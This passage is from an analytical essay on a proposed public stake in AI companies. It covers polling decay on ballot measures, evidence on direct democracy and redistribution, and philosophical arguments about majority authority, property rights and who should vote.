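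Blue Rose also tests campaign messages for Democrats. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the pro-technology Washington think tank ITIF, attacked an earlier Blue Rose survey on AI, conducted in March. ITIF pointed out that the survey made people choose between helping workers at the expense of company profits and letting companies profit while eliminating jobs. The survey also tested an advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a forecast far above mainstream estimates.

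The criticism of those questions is persuasive, but the August survey was better designed because it included an argument for each side. Its remaining weakness is that the pollster wrote the arguments against. In a real campaign, opponents would test their own arguments and spend months repeating the ones that worked. CSAIP calls its one-sentence arguments an "initial read" and warns that popular policies may not be effective.

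### How support falls

*Who Changes Their Minds About Propositions?* (Jarvis, 2013) is the most useful test of how campaigns change such numbers. It compares the final results of 89 California ballot measures between 1998 and 2010 with the first Field Poll survey on each. Interviewers read people the official ballot text, on average four months before the election. The final yes vote was nearly 11 points lower than the yes share among people with an opinion in the first survey. Support fell by more than 20 points on 17 measures and rose on 14.

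Most of the fall came from undecided voters. If they stay in the calculation, the share of all respondents who said yes was only 1.4 points higher than the final yes vote, while opposition grew by nearly 18 points. A typical measure would have moved roughly like this:

| | For | Against | Undecided | Share in favor among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First poll | 48% | 35% | 17% | 58% |
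| Election | 47% | 53% | 0% | 47% |

In this example, the supporting side has lost hardly any voters but has gained none. Jarvis found that measures ahead in their first poll won only 54% of the time, while those that started behind almost always lost.

Other countries show a similar pattern. *Don't trust your poll lead* (Renwick, 2014) extended Lawrence LeDuc's comparison of polls with referendum results to 34 votes. Support for yes fell in 23 of them and rose in 11, and the average fall was about six times as large as the average rise. For years, for example, Irish polls had shown a majority for abolishing the Senate, but voters kept it in 2013.

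Renwick thinks the main reason is that people who are unsure what a change would do choose what they know. Others like the sound of a reform but develop doubts once they think about it. This can be rational. Someone who tells a pollster in June that they support a public AI fund may learn in October that it would take half of the companies in their pension plan, and change their mind.

Voters also find out where their party stands during a campaign. LeDuc (2002), in *Opinion change and voting behaviour in referendums*, noted that referendum voters take some cues from parties and ideology, as they do in elections, and some from quite different sources. Petitpas and Sciarini (2025), in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion in Direct Democracy Campaigns*, used daily data from campaigns on two California sports betting initiatives and two Swiss referendums, one of them on a minimum tax for large companies.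 As election day approached, voters learned more about the arguments and party positions, and more of them voted in line with their beliefs. How much they learned varied a lot between measures.

It is less clear what people do when the arguments they hear conflict with their party's position. Petitpas and Sciarini describe two experiments on California initiatives. In one, people followed their party even against their own first intention, especially if their views on the issue were weak. In the other, people who received substantial information moved away from their party's position. Republicans would face this conflict over a public AI fund if their party campaigned against it. But Trump has said he favors public stakes in AI companies, so their party's advice might not be clear.

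### Applying the average fall to 69%

The Verasight question had no undecided answer, so its 69% can stand in for a first poll among people with an opinion. The average fall in California then gives:

69 − 11 = 58%

The average hides how much individual measures differ. If the changes followed a bell curve with an average fall of 11 points and a standard deviation of 10, about 12 of the 89 California measures would have done better than their first poll and about 16 would have fallen by more than 20 points. The real numbers were 14 and 17, so the curve is a fair approximation. It gives these estimates for the two versions of the question:

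| | "A Senator" | Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| Starting support | 69% | 64% |
| Support after an average fall | 58% | 53% |
| Range covering about two-thirds of outcomes | 48% to 68% | 43% to 63% |
| Fall that would defeat the measure | 19 points | 14 points |
| Chance of defeat | About 21% | About 38% |

These chances are probably too optimistic. The first poll and the final result had a correlation of only 0.38, which means that measures starting unusually high tended to lose more than the average. Suppose the average measure started at 60% and finished at 49%, and that the results were as spread out as the polls. A measure that started at 69%, or 9 points above the average, could then expect to keep only 38% of its advantage:

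49 + 0.38 × 9 ≈ 52%

On those assumptions the chance of defeat would be nearly two in five, even without Sanders's name on the measure.

The sample matters less. The stock transfer was supported by 81% of people aged 18 to 29 and 62% of those 65 or older, and older people vote more. But if the oldest group's share of the electorate were 8 points larger and the youngest group's 8 points smaller, total support would fall by only about 1.5 points.

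A bigger problem is that the Field Poll used the actual ballot text, while Verasight wrote its own question. In 2000 the Field Poll found 30% support for one California measure when it used a short official description and 55% with the version most voters would see. Opposition spending is another difference. California's billionaire tax, opposed by one of the best-funded campaigns in the state, had about 51% among decided voters in October 2026 and finished at 47%. Opponents of a measure taking half of the largest AI companies would have far more to lose.

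### When support holds up

Some proposals keep their early lead. Renwick identifies three situations where this happens. The first is when opinion was settled before the campaign. Polls on Scottish self-government barely moved in 1997 because Scots had debated it for years. By contrast, few Americans had heard of a public AI fund before 2026, and 48% of the Verasight sample supported one only "somewhat".

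Support can also grow if campaigners convince voters that the existing situation cannot last. When several countries voted again on European Union treaties they had rejected, the yes side warned that another no could endanger their membership. After mass layoffs, supporters of an AI fund could make the same argument. Without layoffs, they would have to persuade people that jobs are about to disappear, and the experiments on warnings about automation suggest that this changes few votes.

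The third situation is a revolt against the establishment, which is especially likely when a yes vote carries little risk. New Zealand's 1992 vote on its electoral system had the largest rise among the 34 referendums. Most politicians opposed reform, voters were angry at them, and a yes vote would only lead to a second vote the next year. Anger at political leaders may also have helped the Swiss pension measure in 2024, when some voters reacted against a letter from former ministers.

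AI companies could provoke a similar reaction. In the June survey, 43% of Americans thought the companies' own proposals for regulation mainly served the companies, while 9% thought they mainly protected the public. A heavily funded campaign by those companies might therefore persuade fewer people than its budget suggests. Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union shows that undecided voters don't always protect the status quo. An article in The Conversation after that vote used the name "LeDuc's Law" for undecided voters' usual late move toward the less risky option, and its author had expected Remain to win narrowly.

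## What direct voting does to redistribution and to acceptance of the result

Places where citizens vote directly on taxes and spending have mostly redistributed less in recent decades than places that leave those decisions to legislatures. Meltzer and Richard's model suggests the opposite, since more power for the median voter should usually mean more money taken from the rich. Places that give voters these powers also differ in other ways, and researchers have struggled to separate the effect of direct voting from differences in the voters themselves.

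### Swiss cantons

Switzerland's 26 cantons share a national constitution but give their voters very different powers over public spending. In the 1990s Schwyz held a compulsory vote on any one-off project that cost more than 250,000 francs. Zurich's threshold was 20 million francs, and Vaud had no such votes.

*The Effect of Direct Democracy on Income Redistribution* (Feld, Fischer and Kirchgässner, 2010) scored Swiss cantons on voters' power to propose laws, block them, amend the cantonal constitution and vote on spending. Geneva scored 1.8 and Basel-Landschaft 5.7. In Feld and colleagues' 2006 working paper, which covers 1980 to 1998, a canton that scored one point higher spent about 15% less per person on welfare and 3% less overall, after adjusting for income, age, the governing parties and several other factors.

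Lower welfare spending didn't leave incomes more unequal. Feld and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has everything. For each extra point on the index, inequality before tax was 1.78 Gini points lower, and taxes reduced it by 0.133 points less. But taxes generally do less where incomes are already more equal. Each Gini point of inequality before tax went with 0.073 points of extra redistribution, so the lower starting point would by itself reduce redistribution by:

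1.78 × 0.073 ≈ 0.13

Swiss cantons with more direct voting redistributed less because they had less inequality to correct. Feld and colleagues inferred that these cantons also targeted their welfare spending better.

The inference about welfare is weak. The tax records already count some welfare payments as income before tax, so the calculation mostly captures the effect of taxes. Data from 1992 on 4,178 individuals also did not confirm that incomes before tax were more equal in these cantons.

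Culture is a bigger problem for the whole comparison. The German-speaking cantons averaged 4.9 on the index and the French- and Italian-speaking ones averaged 2.6, so different attitudes to the state among the language groups could look like an effect of voting rights. Feld and colleagues controlled for language, but they couldn't compare each canton with its own past because voting rights barely changed over the 19 years.

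In *Does Direct Democracy Reduce the Size of Government?* (2011), Funk and Gathmann used data on Swiss cantons going back to 1890, which included enough rule changes to compare each canton with itself over time. They found that a compulsory vote on the budget cut a canton's spending by 12%. An earlier estimate by Matsusaka and Feld, based only on 1980 to 1998, was 19%. In *Voter preferences, direct democracy and government spending* (2013), Funk and Gathmann used results from 331 national votes to estimate what each canton's voters wanted. Voters in cantons with strong direct democracy were already less favorable to redistribution. Allowing for this reduced the link between direct democracy and spending by about 20%.

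### US states with and without initiatives

The best-known American study, *Fiscal Effects of the Voter Initiative* (1995) by the economist John Matsusaka, compared states that allow initiatives with those that don't, from 1960 to 1990. Initiative states spent $83 less per person, or about 4%. Their broad taxes were 8% lower, and their charges for services such as college tuition were 7% higher. Charges redistribute less than taxes because the people who use a service pay for it.

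Polls showed that voters in initiative states were no more conservative on average, which suggests that the initiative itself made the difference. But only three states changed their rules during those thirty years, so Matsusaka, like Feld and colleagues, mostly compared different places rather than the same place before and after a change.

Berry (2014), in *Direct versus Representative Democracy*, reproduced the result and found that most of the gap was in state aid to local schools, which usually goes disproportionately to poorer districts. In initiative states, the lowest-spending districts spent about 14% less per pupil than similar districts elsewhere, while the highest-spending districts spent about the same. If the initiative caused this, it hurt poorer children most.

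Berry doubted that the initiative had lowered school spending. He assembled school funding records back to 1889, nine years before South Dakota became the first state to adopt the initiative. The states that would later adopt it already gave about 30% less state aid per pupil than the others. Their total school spending, including local money, was higher than in other states until about 1930, similar until the 1970s and lower from the 1980s. Most of these states had adopted the initiative by 1918, some sixty years before that gap opened, so it is an unlikely explanation. Changes in income fit the timing better. In 1889 income per worker was 30% higher in the typical future initiative state than in the typical other state, and by 2000 it was 6% lower.

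The initiative could still have worked as a threat, if legislators cut school aid because they feared what voters might do. Only one education initiative passed anywhere before 2000, so Berry concluded that any effect would have to come this way. But a later study of nine policies, summarized in Matsusaka's *Direct Democracy and Political Economy*, found that passing an initiative changes policy several times as much as the threat of one. The threat is therefore unlikely to explain such a large gap in school funding.

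### Why spending sometimes rises

Direct voting has gone with higher spending in some places and periods.

| Place and period | Voters' power | Public spending |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss cantons, 1890–2000 | Compulsory vote on the budget | 12% lower |
| US states, 1960–1990 | Initiative | 4% lower |
| US states, 1900–1950 | Initiative | Higher |
| US cities, recent decades | Initiative | Higher |
| Bavarian towns, since 1995 | Initiative | Higher |

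The effect depends partly on the type of vote. A compulsory vote on spending can only stop a project, so it can hardly raise total spending. An initiative can push spending either way, depending on whether officials have been spending more or less than voters want. ProMarket, an online magazine of the University of Chicago, reported Matsusaka's view that state officials now tend to spend more than voters want and city officials less.

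The same reasoning could account for the change over time. Matsusaka (2000) found that initiative states spent more than other states in the first half of the twentieth century. At the time, rural districts in many states had far more legislative seats than their population justified, so voters in the growing cities probably wanted more roads and schools than legislators would approve.

The effect of direct voting also depends on who pays. Bavaria introduced local initiatives in 1995, and the share of voters who must sign for one falls in steps as towns get larger, from 10% in towns of up to 10,000 people to 9% in those just above that size. The economist Zareh Asatryan and colleagues used these steps to compare towns that were otherwise alike, which largely avoids the problem that places choose their own rules. They found that easier initiatives led to larger budgets. German towns get much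 of their money from grants and shared taxes, so residents who demand a new swimming pool may pay only part of the cost.

Turnout can also change the result. Many small Swiss communes make decisions at an open meeting, while others elect a local parliament. Funk and Litschig (2017) found that communes with parliaments spend more on education and administration. Some of the extra administrative spending is the members' pay, but the higher education spending suggests that people who want better schools are less likely to attend a meeting. A vote on AI wealth by ordinary ballot would have less of this problem, particularly if people could vote by mail.

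A tax on AI companies resembles the Bavarian case more than the Swiss one, because most voters would benefit and a few shareholders would bear most of the direct cost, so the finding that direct voting lowers spending applies poorly to AI wealth. The sum is also larger than any these studies cover. Berry put the gap in current spending between American states at $163 a person, perhaps $300 in today's prices, while Sanders promises more than $1,000 from his fund. These studies also measure the effects of voters having such powers for decades, whereas a single vote on a fund could move more money than all the differences they found.

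### Village votes in Indonesia and Afghanistan

Direct voting might still be worth having if it made people accept the result more readily. The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment in Indonesia, where a program gave villages money for small projects such as roads and water supplies. Working with the program, the economist Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 villages to choose their projects either at a meeting of representatives or by a direct vote of residents.

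The two methods led to similar projects, although in villages that voted, the projects women chose were somewhat more likely to be in poorer areas. Residents of the voting villages were nevertheless much more satisfied. They knew more about the project, expected to benefit more from it and said they were more willing to contribute to it. Because villages were randomly assigned to a method, these differences can't be explained by some villages preferring to vote. And because the projects were so similar, the extra satisfaction must have come mostly from the way villages chose them.

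Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov compared secret ballots with traditional consultation meetings in 250 Afghan villages. Local elites influenced the choices made at meetings but not those made by ballot, and people were again more satisfied after a vote. Voting changed decisions more in Afghanistan than in Indonesia, so some of the satisfaction may have come from getting a better result.

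In both experiments, the money came from outside, every village got something, and people whose preferred project lost gave up nothing they already had. The closest counterpart in AI policy is a decision on how to spend an existing fund, such as whether to pay a dividend or improve schools. The experiments provide much less evidence about a vote to take half of a company from its shareholders.

### Tax evasion and life satisfaction

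Taxpayers are a better test because they give something up. Werner Pommerehne and Hannelore Weck-Hannemann estimated how much income people in different Swiss cantons hid from the tax authorities. They found that people hid less where citizens had more say over the budget, even after allowing for tax rates and the risk of being caught. Cultural differences between cantons complicate this comparison, as they do the spending studies.

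Laboratory experiments avoid that problem. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld, one of the economists in the canton study, had groups contribute to a common fund and introduced a fine for people who paid in too little. The fine was too small to make a selfish person contribute. It hardly changed behavior when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose a lot when a group adopted it by vote. Groups that vote for a fine may just contain more cooperative people, so Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman ran an experiment in which a computer sometimes overrode the vote. The same rule still increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it than when the computer imposed it.

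Tyran and Feld's explanation was that people learn from a vote what others in the group are likely to do, and most will pay their share if they expect others to. This makes sense for a tax that everyone pays, but less so for a tax on a few founders, because yes votes from millions of people who will never owe the tax don't show a billionaire whether other billionaires will pay.

The claim that direct voting makes people happier is shakier. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer analyzed a survey of about 6,000 Swiss residents and found that each extra point on the index of direct democracy raised the share who were completely satisfied with their lives by 2.8 percentage points. Between Geneva and Basel-Landschaft that would be:

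(5.7 − 1.8) × 2.8 ≈ 11 points

Foreign residents, who couldn't vote, benefited less from direct democracy, which Frey and Stutzer took as a sign that taking part mattered in itself. But a later team that included Fischer and Kirchgässner used a newer survey and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction once they allowed for language and other cultural differences. The gap between citizens and foreigners also has a simpler explanation, since policies that suit most citizens may suit foreigners less well.

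### Whether the losing side accepts the result

Average satisfaction can rise even if the losers are angry, so the evidence about losers matters most. In an experiment in Swedish schools by Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Gilljam and Mikael Persson, students saw a collective decision as more legitimate when they had voted on it themselves than when representatives or experts had made it. But Esaiasson and colleagues later brought together many experiments on how people react to decisions, and found that getting the outcome one wanted mattered far more than how the decision was made. A fair procedure helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap between losers and winners.

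The size of the win also seems to matter. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues asked Norwegians about imaginary referendums on joining the European Union, varying the turnout, the majority and the result. People were more willing to say that politicians should follow the result when turnout was high, the majority was clear and their own side had won. California's ban on wealth taxes passed with 51.3%, a narrow majority.

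Close results have had different consequences. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected independence by 50.6% to 49.4%, on a turnout of more than 93%, and the separatist government accepted the defeat. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016 by 51.9% to 48.1%, on a turnout of 72%, more than 4 million people signed a petition for another referendum. The country left only in 2020, after two general elections. Turnout may explain part of the difference, but only the British result changed the status quo, taking away rights that the losing side was already using.

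Shareholders who lost a vote on AI wealth would be in the British position, with far more money at stake and more ways to resist. Most could not easily leave, but founders might, as Brin and Page began to do before California's vote. Companies can sue or move some of their work abroad. The village experiments did not test how people behave when they have such options.

People on the winning side can also stop accepting a result. Those who vote for a fund because they expect $1,000 a year may turn against it if Congress spends the money on something else, as Alaska's legislature has done with some of the money from its state's fund. In Olken's villages, people could see the road or well they had chosen because it was nearby. Citizens would notice a fund that pays them directly more easily than one that adds to the general budget, so a fund with direct payments would probably keep more of the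 goodwill that a vote creates.

Acceptance of the result is worth measuring because a fund that a large minority keeps trying to abolish may not last long enough to pay anyone, though acceptance doesn't show whether the voters had a right to bind the losers.

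## Whether a majority has the right to decide, and which majority

Suppose 51% of American voters decided that the public should own half of every large AI company. A founder who voted no could fairly ask why other people's opinions should cost her billions of dollars. Some philosophers would answer that she had the same say as everyone else, so she should accept the result even if it was a mistake. Others think the vote binds her only if voting tends to produce just decisions.

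### The argument from equal say

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, was asking whether courts should strike down laws, but his argument applies to any public decision on which citizens disagree about rights. In outline:

1. People who care about justice disagree about what it requires, and discussion doesn't end the disagreement.
2. They need a common rule anyway. A company can't be half public for some citizens and wholly private for others.
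3. Nobody can settle the question by appealing to the correct theory of justice, because people disagree about which theory is correct.
4. A fair method must therefore give each person's opinion as much weight as anyone else's.
5. Majority voting does this, while a ruling by nine judges gives most people's opinions no weight.

Eisgruber (2012), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, asked how equal respect leads to majority rule in particular. Tossing a coin would also treat everyone equally, since nobody would have any influence. The mathematician Kenneth May gave part of the answer in 1952 when he proved that, with only two options, majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single voter who changes sides break a tie. A coin toss fails the last condition because it ignores how people voted, and a rule that demands 60% for any new tax fails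 the second because it favors the law already in place.

The proof doesn't extend to three or more options. When voters can choose among several ways of dividing money, every plan can lose to another in a majority vote, as happened with Ann, Ben and Cara. Equal say is therefore a better defense of a vote on whether the public should own a stake than of any particular plan for dividing the proceeds.

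Under this argument, those who lose the vote also have a duty to obey the law. *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff 2014) defends the idea that someone who breaks a democratically made law fails to respect the equality of the people who made it. A founder who hid her shares from the fund would be giving her own opinion more weight than those of millions of others.

Waldron was defending elected legislatures, though, and he assumed that they worked reasonably well and that most citizens cared about rights. Legislators can amend a bill when someone shows that it would hurt people unfairly, but nobody can amend an initiative once it is on the ballot.

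He also addressed the fear that a majority will oppress a minority. He distinguished the people who win a vote from the people whose interests the result favors, and saw the danger when they were the same people, as when white voters denied rights to Black citizens. A vote for an AI dividend comes fairly close to that pattern, since almost every yes voter would gain and a few large shareholders would bear most of the loss. But a shareholder who loses money in a vote is a victim of tyranny only if the majority has also wronged her, and voters disagree about whether taking half a company's stock is a wrong.

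### Unequal stakes and permanent losers

The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, also starts from equality but places more limits on what a majority may decide. He argues that justice means advancing everyone's interests equally, that people disagree about how to do this, and that each person therefore needs to be able to see that society treats them as an equal. An equal vote meets that need, so the result binds the losers. A majority that openly treats some people as inferiors destroys the basis of its own authority. It therefore may not take away anyone's vote, basic freedoms or minimum of economic resources.

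A majority decision has no authority if it clearly violates someone's equality, even in a small way. A law barring one innocent citizen from an election or two would not be binding, however many people voted for it. But a seriously unjust law is still binding if it doesn't openly deny anyone's equality. A law taking half of a founder's stock could be very unfair, and she would still have to obey it, provided she kept her vote, her freedoms and enough to live on.

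Christiano makes an exception for a group that almost always loses, because its members have votes but no influence. AI founders don't fit that description. In November 2026 California's billionaires defeated a tax on their wealth and won a constitutional ban on similar ones.

The founders have a better complaint about stakes. Christiano thinks equal votes are fair among people who have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops, and a founder has far more at stake in a vote on AI stock than an ordinary voter. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rule that would give people more votes the more a decision affects them. Suppose a founder with $10 billion would lose half of it and each ordinary voter would gain $1,000. Counting in dollars, she would get:

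$5 billion ÷ $1,000 = 5 million votes

If the rule counts proportions instead and the voter lives on $30,000 a year, she loses 50% and the voter gains 3.3%, so she would get about 15 votes. The choice between these measures could decide the result, and people would disagree about which to use for the same reasons they disagree about justice.

Another proposal, by Goodin and Tanasoca, would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they chose. The founder could then use all of hers on the vote about AI stock, but she would have no say on schools or roads. Ordinary democracy achieves something similar if people's stakes even out across many issues. This argument works well for a legislature that decides everything and fairly well for Switzerland, where citizens vote several times a year, but less well for a single vote on the largest transfer of property in a country's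 history.

### Judging votes by their results

In a 2004 essay, *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just*, the philosopher Richard Arneson denied that anyone has a basic right to an equal say. A vote gives a person some power over other people's lives, and Arneson held that nobody is entitled to such power unless giving it to them leads to more just results than the alternatives. On his view, the support of a 51% majority would not make an AI fund fairer, because its fairness depends only on who ends up with what.

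Jason Brennan, another philosopher, compares voters to a jury. A defendant has a right not to be imprisoned by jurors who ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right when voters make important decisions that the state will enforce. He would consider giving more political power to people who know more. The experiments on ballot wording partly support his worry about uninformed voters, since the least informed were the most likely to favor existing arrangements.

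The difficulty with rule by experts is choosing the experts. David Estlund, a critic of such rule, pointed out that being right doesn't give someone authority over others. Expert rule is especially unsuitable for AI, because many of the people who best understand AI companies work for them or own their shares. They may know how a fund to share AI wealth would affect investment, but that doesn't make them better judges of what is fair.

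A defender of voting can also accept Arneson's standard and argue that democracy meets it. In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, Bagg thinks democracy needs this kind of justification because appeals to the will of the people help its critics. Whether any other arrangement is safer then matters more than whether voters choose wisely. If a few companies come to control much of a country's wealth, public votes may be worth keeping as a check on them even if voters often make mistakes.

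The political theorist Valentini offers a way to reconcile the two positions. She argues that justice requires democracy for its own sake only where people disagree deeply about what justice is. If everyone could see how to divide AI wealth fairly, a procedure that reliably did so would be enough. Sanders and Altman agree that the public should own a stake in AI companies but disagree about whether it should be half, so for now the case for an equal say is strong.

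Even a good record would not establish that citizens have a duty to obey democratic decisions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can think democracy is the best way to make decisions and still deny that duty.

### The owners' claim

The best-known argument against taking the shares applies however people vote. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired without wronging anyone and whatever others freely gave them, however unequal the result. In his example, a million basketball fans each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Because the fans chose to pay, Nozick argued, the state has no right to take the money to restore equality. By the same reasoning, it has no right to take the shares of an AI founder whose customers and investors all paid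 willingly.

Nozick thought that giving a slave a vote would not free him. In his story, a cruel master becomes kinder, lets his slave work elsewhere in return for part of his wages, and finally hands his power to 10,000 people who vote on what the slave must do. In the end they let the slave vote too. Nozick asked at which point the man stopped being a slave.

One reply is that AI companies didn't acquire everything fairly, or at least not by themselves. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that AI depends on publicly funded research, data that many people produced, and knowledge built up over centuries. On this view, the people who contributed should get something back.

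Nozick anticipated arguments like this one. He imagined neighbors who set up a loudspeaker system and take turns entertaining the street for a day. He argued that someone who has enjoyed listening doesn't owe the others a day when his turn comes, because he never agreed to take part. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it, unlike someone who happens to overhear the music.

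That is a good answer, but it supports a duty to share more firmly than a right to force anyone to share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that Nozick was mainly talking about coercion, and that people may owe a contribution that others would be wrong to extract by force. Taxes are coercive, so this concern applies to them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also concede that people may disagree about how much the public is owed and whether everyone should get the same amount.

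Nozick's theory allows one kind of forced payment, compensation for unjustly acquired holdings. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is about 0.1% of the company's value in November 2026. The money went to particular authors and publishers, so compensation of this sort doesn't lead to a dividend for everyone.

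A more radical reply is that law creates property. Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argued in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002) that people have no natural claim to their pre-tax income, because there would be hardly any income without a state funded by taxes. This argument fits AI shares unusually well, because a share is a legal invention that lets investors own part of a company without being liable for its debts. Patent and trade secret law protects the company's methods, and copyright law decides whether the company must pay for the books it trains on. A founder can't treat the $10 billion as hers and the tax as an intrusion, because the same legal system produced both.

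This reply seems to let a majority take anything, since houses and savings accounts also depend on law. But the rules still have to be fair, and it is unfair to change them suddenly on people who relied on them. This is a reason to object to California's use of a past date to decide who owed the billionaire tax. By the same logic, people who bought Anthropic stock in November 2026, after Sanders had introduced his bill, have less reason to feel cheated by a public stake than those who invested in 2021.

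Nozick's argument, applied fully, would also rule out the taxes that pay for public schools. Few opponents of an AI fund reject school taxes, and those who accept them can't object to an AI tax merely because it is compulsory. They have to explain why this tax takes too much or falls on the wrong people, and voters can decide whether they are right.

Courts could still act as a second check. *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (Fallon 2008) argues that both legislatures and courts should be able to veto laws that might violate fundamental rights. This makes sense if wrongly blocking a law does less harm than wrongly passing one. But American courts struck down about 170 labor laws in the early twentieth century, and according to Waldron, even supporters of judicial review count this among its bad results. A court that protects shareholders in the name of rights may leave people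 who have lost their jobs without help that they also have a right to.

### Voting oneself a payment

Critics of a dividend often object that voters would be paying themselves with other people's money. John Stuart Mill made the point in 1861, when he proposed that only taxpayers should elect the assembly that sets taxes. He wrote that people who pay nothing have "every motive to be lavish". California's billionaire tax fits his description because hardly anyone who voted on it would have owed it.

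The usual answer to the objection that a majority would be voting itself money is that owners who vote against a tax are also voting on their own money. A judge with a financial interest in a case steps aside, but if everyone with a financial interest in AI wealth did the same, nobody would be left to vote.

However, the two kinds of voter aren't always in the same position. Someone who votes to keep her own house isn't behaving like a neighbor who votes to take it. But if two people both have a plausible claim to a lost wallet, neither is greedier than the other for wanting it. Whether voting for a dividend is like the house or the wallet depends on whether the owners are entitled to all of their shares, which Nozick and his critics dispute. The complaint about selfish voters therefore works only if Nozick is right.

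A voter can also have a good reason to support a policy that happens to benefit her. The test is whether she would support the same rule if she had to pay. Many voters seem to look beyond their own interests, as Colorado voters did when they gave up tax refunds to fund schools.

### A floor outside the vote

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American political philosopher John Rawls separated "constitutional essentials", which everyday politics shouldn't reopen, from other questions of justice, which citizens may settle by ordinary votes. His essentials include a social minimum that covers everyone's basic needs, because people without food or shelter can't make use of their political rights.

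Rawls's constitutional essentials don't include his difference principle, which allows economic inequality only where it benefits the worst-off as much as possible. He left it out for practical reasons. It is easier to tell whether people have enough to eat than whether a particular inequality helps the poor, which experts can dispute indefinitely. It is also easier to get citizens to agree on a minimum.

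On this view, a basic floor would be outside the vote and any sharing above the floor would be inside it. Sanders's dividend is clearly above the floor. At about $1,030 a year, it is roughly one-fifteenth of the US poverty line for a person living alone, which is about $16,000. If the fund's yearly payout went only to people with no other income, it could keep this many of them at the poverty line:

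$350 billion ÷ $16,000 ≈ 22 million people

Rawls's view implies that if AI put 22 million people out of work and no other program supported them, supporting them would have to come first. A majority could still choose an equal dividend, but only after providing for them some other way.

Germany already has a floor of this kind. In 2010 its constitutional court ruled that the state must guarantee everyone a minimum to live on, and it based this right partly on human dignity, which no majority can remove from the constitution. Hamburg's voters could therefore reject a basic income trial in 2025 without putting anyone's basic support at risk.

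A floor is worth little, though, if voters can refuse every tax that would pay for it. Voters must therefore be allowed to choose among taxes but not to reject them all. The level of the floor is also open to dispute, and Waldron's argument about disagreement applies equally to it. The German court dealt with this by leaving the figure to the legislature but requiring a transparent and realistic method of calculation.

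Rawls's division becomes less useful if AI replaces most paid work. Keeping every American at the poverty line would cost about $5.4 trillion a year, more than fifteen times what Sanders's fund would pay. Most decisions about sharing AI wealth would concern the guaranteed minimum, so a majority would have little to decide except who pays.

### Unequal campaign money

If a majority's authority comes from equal say, it matters that opponents of California's billionaire tax raised about ten times as much as its supporters. Although everyone had one vote, a few people had far more influence over what voters heard. *Is There a Human Right to Democracy?* quotes Rawls's principle of participation, which gives citizens an equal right "to take part in, and to determine the outcome of" lawmaking. Rawls thought this meant equally able and motivated citizens should have roughly the same chance of influencing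 politics, whatever their wealth.

In 1976, banks and other companies in Massachusetts wanted to spend money campaigning against a ballot measure allowing a graduated income tax, but state law prohibited it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the companies had a right to spend the money. AI companies would have the same right in a US vote on their own shares.

In *Authority Equality and Democracy*, Marmor argues that the debate before a vote and the vote itself call for different kinds of equality. This seems right. Votes can be exactly equal, but influence in a debate can't be, because some people are more persuasive or better known. The debate should instead let each side put its case to most voters. Supporters of California's tax did this, partly because news coverage was heavy, but they could not afford to answer the warning about retirement accounts as often as voters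 heard it.

Unequal spending therefore makes a result less convincing, but the result still counts. A close vote after a one-sided campaign is poor evidence of what voters would have wanted if they had heard both sides properly. Supporters of the tax should still accept that California doesn't have one, but they have a good reason to ask voters again. The same standard applies to results they like. In Washington State, supporters of the income tax on high earners had far more money than its opponents.

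### Who belongs to the majority

All of these arguments assume that someone has already decided who may vote. The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that democratic theory had neglected this question, which theorists now call the boundary problem. A vote can't settle it, because people would first have to agree on who could take part in that vote. For AI wealth the choice of boundary makes an enormous difference to what each person would get. If each of the groups below could claim the whole $350 billion a year for itself, the equal shares would be:

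| Group | People | Yearly share |
|---|---|---|
| California | 39 million | about $9,000 |
| United States | 340 million | about $1,030 |
| World | 8.2 billion | about $43 |

Every group has a financial reason to exclude the people just outside it.

The most popular answer to who should vote is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whom a decision affects. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to people's wish for a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, argues that the principle would include far more people than most expect. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who the voters are. The only way to avoid this circularity is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means giving nearly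 everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepted that in an ideal world there would be no limit on who could vote, though there should still be limits on what they could vote about. Many critics take this unlimited electorate as a reason to reject the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. Nozick's counterexample is a woman who receives proposals from four men. Her answer will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Being affected isn't enough to give someone a vote when the decision belongs to somebody else. AI founders could argue that decisions about their shares likewise belong to them.

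An alternative is to give the vote to everyone who must obey the law. This all-subjected principle gives a more manageable electorate, and it fits the idea that voting justifies the state's use of force. But it isn't obvious who is subject to a law. For example, a US tax on AI shares would apply to a Canadian who owned some. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) concluded that the principle has serious difficulties even in its best form, and that it might work better as one part of the all-affected principle.

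### People outside the country

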